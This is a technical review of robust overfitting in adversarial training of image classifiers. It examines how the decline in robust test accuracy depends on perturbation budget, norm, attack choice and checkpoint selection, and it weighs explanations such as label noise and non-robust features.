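# How robust overfitting depends on perturbation budget, model capacity and training length

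## What robust overfitting is and how it is measured

In robust overfitting, a neural network starts getting worse partway through training at withstanding adversarial attacks on new images, while it keeps getting better at withstanding the same attacks on its training images. This happens in adversarial training, a standard way of making image classifiers hard to fool. It surprised researchers because it is mostly absent from ordinary training of large networks. Practitioners usually train those networks for as long as they can, and accuracy on new images tends to keep improving.

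An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, even though the classifier labels the original correctly. In photographs, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. Adversarial training generates these examples throughout training and trains the network on them instead of the originals.

### The objective, the attack and the budget

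Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set adversarial training up as two nested problems. For a training set of $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation added to image $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss (normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability). The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: find the change, within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the weights now have to bring down the worst-case loss.

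Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical inside a training loop, so nearly everyone approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation inside the budget and repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, then clips any change that exceeds the budget. "PGD-10" means ten such steps. Training then updates the network's weights once on the altered images and moves to the next batch. Each attack step needs its own gradient, so Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, put the computation for training with $N$ attack steps at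 about $N$ times that of ordinary training.

To test how well PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. An isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist, but the result suggests that gradient-based attacks would have trouble finding it.

A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one number, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squares), so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes. For ℓ2 attacks, PGD follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and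 shrinks the perturbation back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it exceeds that length.

A common ℓ2 budget for small images is 128/255, or about 0.5. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 values, so this budget allows a change of 128 levels in one value or roughly 2.3 levels in all of them. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 that changes every value by the full 8 levels has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 budget of 128/255 therefore does not allow a bigger attack than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, even though the number is larger.

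Most of the experiments use small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes. SVHN consists of house-number digits from street photographs, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual small network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network whose blocks add their input to their output. Its "pre-activation" version reorders the operations inside each block. A Wide ResNet has the same kind of blocks with more channels in each. For example, WRN-28-10 has depth 28 and ten times the base number of channels.

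### The fall in robust accuracy

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet of width factor 10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a 10-step PGD attack. They trained the network for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

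Shortly after the first drop, robust test error (the share of test images that the network gets wrong under attack) reached its low of 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of the run, while robust error on the training images kept falling. The rise of 8.2 percentage points in robust test error is the best-to-final gap, defined as robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint (the best saved copy of the weights) minus robust test accuracy at the end of training. On a test set of 10,000 images, this means the final network correctly classifies about 820 fewer images under attack than the best checkpoint did.

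The same pattern appeared on the other small datasets and under both norms. All figures below are test error in percent, from PGD adversarial training by Rice and colleagues. The last column gives error on unaltered ("clean") images at the same two points.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust error | Final robust error | Gap (points) | Clean error, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
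| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 → 39.9 |

The ℓ2 gap is smaller on every dataset. This is weak evidence about the norms themselves, because the ℓ2 attack at this budget is also weaker (the best robust errors are 14 or 15 points lower). The CIFAR-10 runs also used different networks, a Wide ResNet for ℓ∞ and a pre-activation ResNet-18 for ℓ2, which may account for some of the difference between 8.2 and 2.7. Rice and colleagues also saw robust accuracy fall when they continued training released ImageNet models, under a range of learning-rate schedules, and at every network width they tried.

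Rice and colleagues define "best" as the single lowest error of the run and "final" as the mean error over the last five epochs. Robust error fluctuates from epoch to epoch, and its minimum is partly luck, so the gap comes out slightly above zero even when robust error isn't rising over training. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where the gap is 8.2 points and the standard deviation over the last five epochs is 0.4. It matters more for SVHN under ℓ2, where the gap is 1.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.27. In one CIFAR-10 run with extra unlabelled images, Rice and colleagues found a gap of 6.9 points, which they attributed mainly to fluctuation because the last five epochs had a standard deviation of 4.3. The learning curve is therefore worth checking alongside the gap. Conventions also vary between papers. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust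 Optimization* (2025), for example, takes the last epoch alone as "final".

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found similar timing in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108.

### Effects that are easy to confuse with it

Robust overfitting often occurs together with a large robust generalization gap, but the two are different. The generalization gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy at one checkpoint, while the best-to-final gap is the drop in robust test accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one. If robust test accuracy rises to 50% and stays there while robust training accuracy climbs to 100%, the generalization gap is 50 points but there is no robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) makes the same distinction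 between having low robust training error but high test error and having test performance that gets worse with further training.

Large generalization gaps are easy to produce. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularization and got almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. None of the CIFAR-10 models they tested came close to that on test images.

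Clean accuracy doesn't reliably reveal robust overfitting either. In five of the six rows of the table, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose. The exception is CIFAR-100 under ℓ2, where both rose. Rice and colleagues also saw clean error rise from 15.7% to 33.9% in an ℓ2 run on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss balances clean accuracy against robustness.

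Then there is catastrophic overfitting, which has a confusingly similar name and a different cause. It occurs when researchers try to save time by training against a single-step attack, usually the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

FGSM is PGD with a single full-size step and no random start. Wong and colleagues, who named catastrophic overfitting, found that a reasonably robust network trained with FGSM could drop to 0% accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs. One of their CIFAR-10 models finished with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD at 8/255. They suspected that the training attack lacked variety. Without a random start, FGSM either moves each pixel value up or down by the full budget or leaves it unchanged, and a network can learn to resist exactly those changes while remaining vulnerable to changes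 of intermediate size. Starting from a random perturbation raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, with most of the drop occurring within 75 batches. The network stayed robust to the FGSM attack used in training, and its clean accuracy rose. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy falls by several points over many epochs, and the network is still fairly robust at the end.

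Running a strong attack on the *training* images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD succeeds even on the training images, because the network has overfitted to a weak attack rather than to particular images. Wong and colleagues detected this with a 5-step PGD attack on a single batch. In robust overfitting, the network stays robust on the training images and loses robustness only on the test images. A run can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still show robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM and shortened its step to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting did not occur, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% at the end.

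### The choice of attack and of checkpoint

Robust accuracy is always measured under a particular attack, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, with the same weights and perturbation budget.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in the standard PGD attack. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves it stuck. Its cross-entropy loss also goes flat when a network is very confident, which leaves the attack with no gradient to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now a common yardstick and combines four attacks:

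- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same method with a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Rice and colleagues had reported 58% for their CIFAR-10 model, and Croce and Hein measured 53.42%.

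A stronger attack lowers both ends of the best-to-final gap, but not necessarily by the same amount. Dong and colleagues evaluated one ResNet-18, trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under four attacks. (C&W is an attack whose loss is the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. Dong and colleagues print its gap as 7.48, but their own best and final figures differ by 6.48.)

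| Attack | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.64 | 44.92 | 7.72 |
| PGD-1000 | 51.22 | 42.74 | 8.48 |
| C&W-1000 | 50.11 | 43.63 | 6.48 |
| AutoAttack | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |

AutoAttack takes 4.9 points off the best checkpoint and only 3.1 off the final one, so the gap shrinks. PGD does not always give the larger gap, however. In the SVHN experiment of Dong and colleagues, the gap is 7.54 under PGD-10 and 8.37 under AutoAttack. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) also reports a larger gap under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, at 4.97 compared with 4.43 under 20-step PGD. That second ResNet-18 had a different training recipe (120 epochs, a lower starting learning rate and stronger weight decay), and its gaps are smaller than those of Dong and colleagues under both kinds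 of attack. Gaps from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the attack and the recipe both match.

Dong and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score under PGD-10, then ran the other attacks on that same checkpoint. Another epoch may well have scored higher under AutoAttack, so the 5.90 in the AutoAttack row is a lower bound on the gap they would have found if they had chosen the checkpoint by its AutoAttack score.

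They made that choice on the test set, as Rice and colleagues did for their main results. Strictly speaking, test images should play no part in selecting a model. Rice and colleagues checked how much this matters by holding back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and stopping a pre-activation ResNet-18 where robust error on those images was lowest. The chosen checkpoint had 46.9% robust test error, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

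Whether a paper reports the best checkpoint or the last one matters far more. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES's reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which had looked like a clear advance over plain PGD training, depended on stopping early. When TRADES was trained to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. Plain PGD training reached 42.3% when stopped at its own best checkpoint and tested with the same network design and 20-step attack.

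## How the decline changes with the perturbation budget

Most published measurements of the decline use one of two standard budgets, 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 128/255 under ℓ2, but several groups have trained the same network at a range of budgets and compared the learning curves. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, robust test accuracy falls little or not at all at the smallest budgets. The fall grows with the budget up to about 8/255 or 10/255, then shrinks when measured in percentage points. Measured as a share of the network's best robust accuracy, it barely changes between 8/255 and 16/255, though only one sweep has enough figures to check this.

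### Two budgets in every sweep

Papers that sweep the training budget differ in how they set the test budget. Some match the two, so that a network trained at 2/255 is also tested at 2/255. The gap then measures how much the network loses of the robustness it was trained for. Others test every network at the same budget, usually 8/255. This helps identify the network most robust to attacks of that size, but the gap can mislead at both ends of the sweep. A network trained without any attack has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255 to lose, so its gap is close to zero. A network trained at 16/255 may be losing robustness to attacks larger than 8/255, which the test doesn't include.

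There is some direct evidence for the second problem. In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 at 8/255 and attacked its best and last checkpoints at a range of test budgets. The last checkpoint did slightly better than the best one against weak attacks but much worse against strong ones. So the same training run can show no robust overfitting or a lot of it, depending on the test budget.

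Testing all networks at the same budget also mixes the decline with a separate effect of the training budget. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared networks with training budgets from 0 to 12/255 under 20-step PGD at four fixed strengths. At each strength, the network with the lowest error had a training budget larger than the test budget, but not the largest one tried. The ResNet-18 trained at 12/255 had up to 8% more error than the best one. Robust accuracy at a fixed test budget therefore rises and then falls as the training budget grows, and overfitting late in training need not be the cause.

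Three groups ran the main sweeps with multi-step PGD: Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*; Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*; and Wei and colleagues. All three started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150.

| Study | Data and network | Training budgets (units of 1/255) | Test budget |
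|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Han and colleagues | CIFAR-10, pre-activation ResNet-18 | ℓ∞: 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Same as training |
| Yu, Han and colleagues | CIFAR-100 and SVHN, pre-activation ResNet-18; CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | ℓ∞: 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 | Same as training |
| Yu, Han and colleagues | CIFAR-10, pre-activation ResNet-18 | ℓ2: 0, 16, 32, 64, 128, 160 | Same as training |
| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, pre-activation ResNet-18 | ℓ∞: 2, 4, 6, 8, and separately 8, 12, 16 | Not stated, probably same as training |
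| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, pre-activation ResNet-18 | ℓ∞: 0 to 20 | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, pre-activation ResNet-18 | ℓ∞: 8 until the first learning-rate cut, then 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 | Fixed at 8 |

With a larger budget, the attack's steps must also cover a larger distance. Wei and colleagues kept the number of PGD steps at ten and set the step size to a quarter of the budget. Wang and colleagues kept the step size at 2/255 and took more steps, up to 25 at a budget of 20/255. In both cases the steps add up to about 2.5 times the budget, so the attack had enough steps to reach the edge of the budget in the large-budget runs.

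### Budgets up to 10/255

Yu, Han and colleagues found no robust overfitting when the budget was small and a pronounced fall in robust accuracy when it was large. The pattern held on all three datasets, for both networks and under both norms. They matched the test budget to the training budget, so robust accuracy at small budgets was high enough to fall substantially, but it did not. They report learning curves without the best and final robust accuracy for each budget, so the size of the fall at 4/255 or 6/255 is hard to determine.

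Dong and colleagues reported the same pattern on CIFAR-10 for both plain PGD training and TRADES, and neither showed a fall at small budgets. They too presented curves, and they did not state whether the test budget changed with the training budget. Their result is useful mainly because it shows that the pattern isn't peculiar to one training loss.

In Wei and colleagues' curves for budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, the fall is more severe at larger budgets. They called it "relatively less pronounced" at 2/255, which is a weaker claim than saying that it does not occur. They used the same network, dataset and learning-rate schedule as Yu, Han and colleagues, whose sweep also included 2/255.

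The two descriptions may not conflict. None of these papers gives a number for the gap at 2/255, and one author could reasonably call a fall of half a point "none" while another calls it "less pronounced". Epoch-to-epoch fluctuation alone would also leave a small positive gap. The evidence supports a much smaller fall at 2/255 than at 8/255, but is not enough to establish whether the fall at 2/255 is zero.

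At a small budget, robustness can be much lower on test images than on training images even when the curve is flat. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports ResNet-18 runs with budgets from 0 to 8/255, in which this robust generalization gap was already large at 2/255 and grew with the budget.

### Budgets above 8/255

Yu, Han and colleagues tested budgets up to 10/255 and found that the decline in robust test accuracy grew with the budget. Wang and colleagues tested budgets up to 20/255 and found that the decline peaked at around 10/255, then became smaller. They attribute the smaller decline at larger budgets to the attack's strength matching the network's ability to fit its training images.

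They did not state the test budget for this sweep, so the curve is ambiguous on its own. A test fixed at 8/255 could partly produce the inverted U, because models trained with small budgets would have no robust accuracy to lose and models trained with large budgets would face a comparatively weak attack. Other work makes the shape more credible. The matched tests of Yu, Han and colleagues confirm the rise, and figures from Wei and colleagues support the fall.

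These studies report no other best and final accuracies for training at a constant budget above 8/255. The accuracies below come from Wei and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from them, and the final column does not appear in their paper.

| Training budget | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11.1% |
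| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 11.9% |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10.2% |

Wei and colleagues did not name the test attack, but their figures at 8/255 look like AutoAttack results. For the same network and schedule, Yu, Han and colleagues measured a best accuracy of 47.99% and a final accuracy of 42.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.29% and 44.43% under 20-step PGD. The test budget probably rose with the training budget, because best accuracy drops steeply down the table. When Wang and colleagues raised the training budget to 16/255 partway through training and tested at 8/255, best accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 49.6%.

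Between 8/255 and 16/255, the gap in percentage points shrinks by about 40%. Out of 10,000 test images, the final network classifies 530 fewer correctly under attack than the best checkpoint at 8/255, and 320 fewer at 16/255. Wei and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting diminishes, which is true of the absolute decline. However, the best checkpoint at 16/255 also classifies far fewer images correctly under attack, and the relative decline is about a tenth at every budget in the table.

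The evidence that larger budgets reduce the decline is even weaker if we count only accuracy above 10%. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack. The final networks lose 14% of their accuracy above that level at 8/255, 16% at 12/255 and 15% at 16/255.

These shares can't be ranked reliably against each other, because each budget has only one best and one final figure, both from a single run. Dong and colleagues trained a similar network three times at 8/255 and found that the gap under AutoAttack varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.26 points. A shift of that size would change the shares in the table by between half a point and a point, which is about as large as the differences between them. The drop from 5.3 to 3.2 points is much larger than this variation between runs.

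Large budgets therefore relieve robust overfitting in terms of the number of images lost, but there is little evidence that they reduce the proportion of best robust accuracy that is lost. Best robust accuracy falls as a matched budget rises, so the inverted U would eventually turn downward even if every network lost the same proportion. In the figures of Wei and colleagues, this fall in best accuracy alone accounts for nearly all of the decrease in images lost between 8/255 and 16/255. The proportion lost might still fall between 16/255 and 20/255, where Wang and colleagues provide a curve but no best and final accuracies.

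Comparisons between datasets also depend on whether the decline is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the best accuracy. Yu, Han and colleagues tested a pre-activation ResNet-18 with 20-step PGD at 8/255 and measured declines of 7.86 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.62 points on CIFAR-100. The decline was 15% of the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 27% on CIFAR-100, where the best accuracy was only 28.01%.

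At very large budgets, the decline may be absent simply because the network fails to fit its training images and so cannot overfit them. Dong and colleagues found that at 32/255 neither PGD training nor TRADES could bring robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images close to 100%. At 64/255, PGD training did not converge at all, while TRADES reached about 50% on the training images.

Single-step training needs separate treatment because catastrophic overfitting sets in as the budget grows. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a single-step method with adaptive step sizes, compares four single-step methods on CIFAR-10 at 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. MultiGrad's accuracy under 10-step PGD was 36.65% at 12/255 and 0.00% at 16/255, while N-FGSM's declined smoothly from 66.44% at 4/255 to 29.23% at 16/255. These results show where single-step training breaks down, but they can't be used to measure robust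 overfitting because the paper reports only one accuracy per method at each budget, not separate accuracies for the best and final checkpoints.

### Raising the budget partway through training

Wang and colleagues ran another experiment that supports large budgets much more strongly, though it addresses a different question. They trained at 8/255 until the first learning-rate cut, then raised the budget. They tested every network at 8/255, using a running average of its weights over training. The robust accuracies below are under 20-step PGD, and the share is again calculated from their figures.

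| Budget after the first cut | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of best | Final clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 55.05 | 47.60 | 7.45 | 13.5% | 84.94 |
| 10/255 | 56.63 | 50.63 | 6.00 | 10.6% | 82.48 |
| 12/255 | 57.09 | 53.13 | 3.96 | 6.9% | 80.25 |
| 14/255 | 56.42 | 54.04 | 2.38 | 4.2% | 76.70 |
| 16/255 | 55.09 | 54.27 | 0.82 | 1.5% | 73.11 |

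Here the gap nearly disappears by either measure, because best accuracy hardly changes. Under AutoAttack it also shrinks, from 6.06 points to 1.05. Against an 8/255 attack, the final network trained at 16/255 is 6.7 points more robust than the one trained at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is nearly 12 points lower.

The experiment can't establish that these networks stopped overfitting at the budget they were training on, because an 8/255 test is a weak attack for a network training at 16/255. Yu, Zhou and colleagues saw the last checkpoint hold up best against weak attacks. The experiment also doesn't contradict the roughly constant share in Wei and colleagues' figures, since they trained at the large budget from the start and probably tested at that budget too.

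*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) later tested the same change on two methods that already had almost no decline: its own and ReBAT, Wang and colleagues' combination of weight averaging and a gentler learning-rate cut. Raising the budget to 10/255 after the first learning-rate cut increased final accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.4 points for both methods, but reduced final clean accuracy by more than 3 points. A larger late budget seems to help mostly by preventing the decline, so it adds little to methods that already prevent it.

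### Why ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets don't line up

The ℓ2 sweep of Yu, Han and colleagues has a similar shape to their ℓ∞ sweeps, with no decline at small budgets and a clear one at large budgets. The most obvious way to convert between the two scales might be to compare the lengths of the perturbations.

Yu, Han and colleagues measured a decline of 3.41 points, from 69.27% to 65.86%, with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. That budget is enough to change every value by about 2.3 levels, yet the decline is slight or absent with an ℓ∞ budget of a little over 2/255, so the length of the perturbation alone doesn't explain the decline. Unlike an ℓ∞ attacker at 2/255, the ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change, for example by moving 160 values by 10 levels each and leaving the rest alone. An ℓ∞ attacker at 8/255 can't move any value by 10 levels, but it can change every value by 8, which is far beyond the ℓ2 budget.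 Neither of the two standard budgets contains the other, so it makes no sense to call one of them larger.

Neither the ℓ∞ nor the ℓ2 norm reliably produces the larger decline. When Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD, they found a decline of about 7.7 points at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 3.1 at ℓ2 128/255. With TRADES, the decline was larger under ℓ2, at 4.2 points compared with 2.8 under ℓ∞. All four figures are for 10-step PGD attacks.

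### Why there is no universal threshold

These sweeps don't establish a budget below which robust overfitting never occurs. They sample only a few budgets, so even for one network the onset could lie anywhere between two neighbouring points. The onset also moves when other parts of the setup change. Yu, Han and colleagues measured a gap of 1.93 points on SVHN, 3.41 on CIFAR-10 and 6.04 on CIFAR-100, all with the same pre-activation ResNet-18 and the same ℓ2 budget of 128/255.

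Whether a given budget causes robust overfitting can also depend on the network's width. Yu, Zhou and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of depth 34 at 8/255 and saw robust overfitting at width factor 7 but not at width factor 1.

Combining sweeps from different papers won't locate the threshold either. At 8/255, with a pre-activation ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 20-step PGD, Yu, Han and colleagues report a gap of 7.86 points, while Wang and colleagues, who chose the best checkpoint on held-out images, report 6.31. These nominally similar runs differ by 1.5 points, which is most of the 2.1-point difference that Wei and colleagues report between 8/255 and 16/255. The evidence for the peak near 10/255 is similarly limited, since it comes from one network on one dataset.

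The largest usable budget also depends on the model. Yu, Zhou and colleagues found that at a budget of 40/255, training collapsed for a pre-activation ResNet-18, while a WRN-34-10 still learned normally.

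## Explanations of why the budget matters

In the sweeps, robust test accuracy hardly declines when the budget is small, and it declines by fewer percentage points at 16/255 than at 8/255. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these two effects, most of which explain the first more convincingly than the second. In separate theoretical work, researchers study how large the budget can be before fitting every adversarial training image harms accuracy on new images.

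### Wrong labels on altered images

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) starts from the fact that adversarial training gives an altered image the same label as the original. If the attack makes a picture of a cat look slightly more like a dog, the correct label becomes less certain, but training still treats the picture as definitely a cat.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 almost identical pictures that are all certainly cats, and the attack lowers the true probability of "cat" from 100% to 90%. Anyone labelling the altered pictures would call about 100 of them something else. All 1,000 are still labelled "cat" in the training set, so about 10% of the labels are wrong. A large network that trains for long enough memorises wrong labels, which lowers its accuracy on new images.

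To bring in the budget, Dong, Liu and Shang prove a lower bound on $p_e$, the share of wrong labels in the altered training set:

$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\rho}}$$

- $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, here an ℓ2 length.
- $q$ is the quality of the data: the average probability that an original image really belongs to its labelled class.
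- $L$ is the fastest rate at which that probability can change as the image changes.
- $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the probability around the image (the extreme eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives).
- $N$ is the number of training images, and $\rho$ is the chance that an unlucky sample breaks the bound.

The proof uses a hypothetical one-step attack that knows the true label probabilities. If an image's label is slightly uncertain, the probability of its class is not at its peak, so it has a slope that the attack can follow to lower it. The first term is the drop in probability if the slope stayed constant. The slope may flatten along the way, so the second term subtracts the most that curvature could reduce the drop. The third term allows for sampling error.

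Take $q=0.8$, $L=1$, $\sigma_m=4$, $\sigma_M=5$, $N=50{,}000$ and $\rho=0.05$. These values are only illustrative. The sampling term is then 0.6 percentage points at every budget.

| Budget ε | Slope term | Curvature term | Lower bound on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.16 | 6.4% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.24 | 9.6% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.32 | 12.8% | 12.8% | −0.6% |

The bound peaks at $\epsilon=(1-q)\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$, which is 0.16 in this example. It falls at larger budgets because the proof's allowance for curvature grows with the square of the budget. This weakens the guarantee without improving the labels, so the bound's resemblance to the inverted U is a coincidence. A lower bound of −0.6%, for example, holds whether none of the labels are wrong or half of them are.

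Label noise should keep growing with the budget, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. If the attack finds the worst perturbation, raising the budget can only lower the probability of the original label or leave it unchanged. So label noise explains why the decline is slight at small budgets, but not why it gets smaller at large ones.

The proof also supports weaker conclusions about real training than the formula suggests. For an ℓ∞ attack, it multiplies the curvature term by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values (the inequality it relies on gives $d$). Even with $\sqrt{d}$ and the same constants, the bound for a CIFAR-10 image would peak at a budget about 55 times smaller than without this factor. A companion theorem replaces the true probabilities with those of a trained network. For each unit of budget, its lower bound gains at most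 half of the network's maximum rate of change and loses at least twice that rate, so the bound is always negative and guarantees nothing.

The experiments are better evidence. Dong, Liu and Shang used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to alter 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, keeping the original labels. They then trained a WRN-28-5 on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs, with a constant learning rate and no further attacks. The network clearly overfitted with perturbations of 16/255, but not on the unaltered images. As a control, they replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise, which is random and unrelated to the image's class. The noise caused no overfitting, even though they raised it to as much as 80/255 so that it would damage test accuracy about as much as the attack had.

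The Gaussian noise control shows that corrupting the inputs doesn't always cause robust overfitting. It doesn't establish that wrong labels are the cause, because Gaussian noise also lacks the patterns of other classes that an attack adds. People usually can't see a perturbation of 8/255, so it is unclear in what sense an image's true label has changed. Dong, Liu and Shang would reply that a slight shift in the label probabilities is enough, since it affects every training image.

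They also tried correcting the labels by replacing each copied label with a weighted average of an adversarially trained network's softened predictions (80%) and the original label (20%). For a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this reduced the best-to-final gap under AutoAttack from 5.93 points to 0.25. This shows that the copied labels matter, although other explanations of robust overfitting also imply that softer labels should help.

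### A contest between the attack and the weight updates

Wang and colleagues object that explanations borrowed from ordinary training, such as label noise, don't show why adversarial training overfits and ordinary training hardly does. This is a weak objection to Dong, Liu and Shang's label noise explanation, because the noise they describe disappears when the budget is zero. But the objection leads to a different explanation, based on how the attack in adversarial training changes whenever the network does.

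Wang and colleagues treat training as a game between PGD and the weight updates. PGD exploits non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class in ordinary images but that a perturbation within the budget can reverse. A larger budget can reverse more patterns, so more features count as non-robust.

Suppose PGD adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training picture of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. Early in training, the network cannot fit many such examples, and the attack and the network stay evenly matched. Once the learning rate drops, the network can make finer adjustments. It memorises the altered picture as a cat, and so learns to treat the dog-like pattern as evidence of a cat. A test picture of a dog already contains that pattern, so an attack only has to strengthen it to make the network classify the dog as a cat. Test images therefore become easier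 to attack.

Robust overfitting therefore requires an attack strong enough to add many non-robust features and a network strong enough to memorise them. At small budgets, there are few of these harmful features to memorise. At very large budgets, the attack is too strong for the network to fit the perturbed examples well, so it memorises less.

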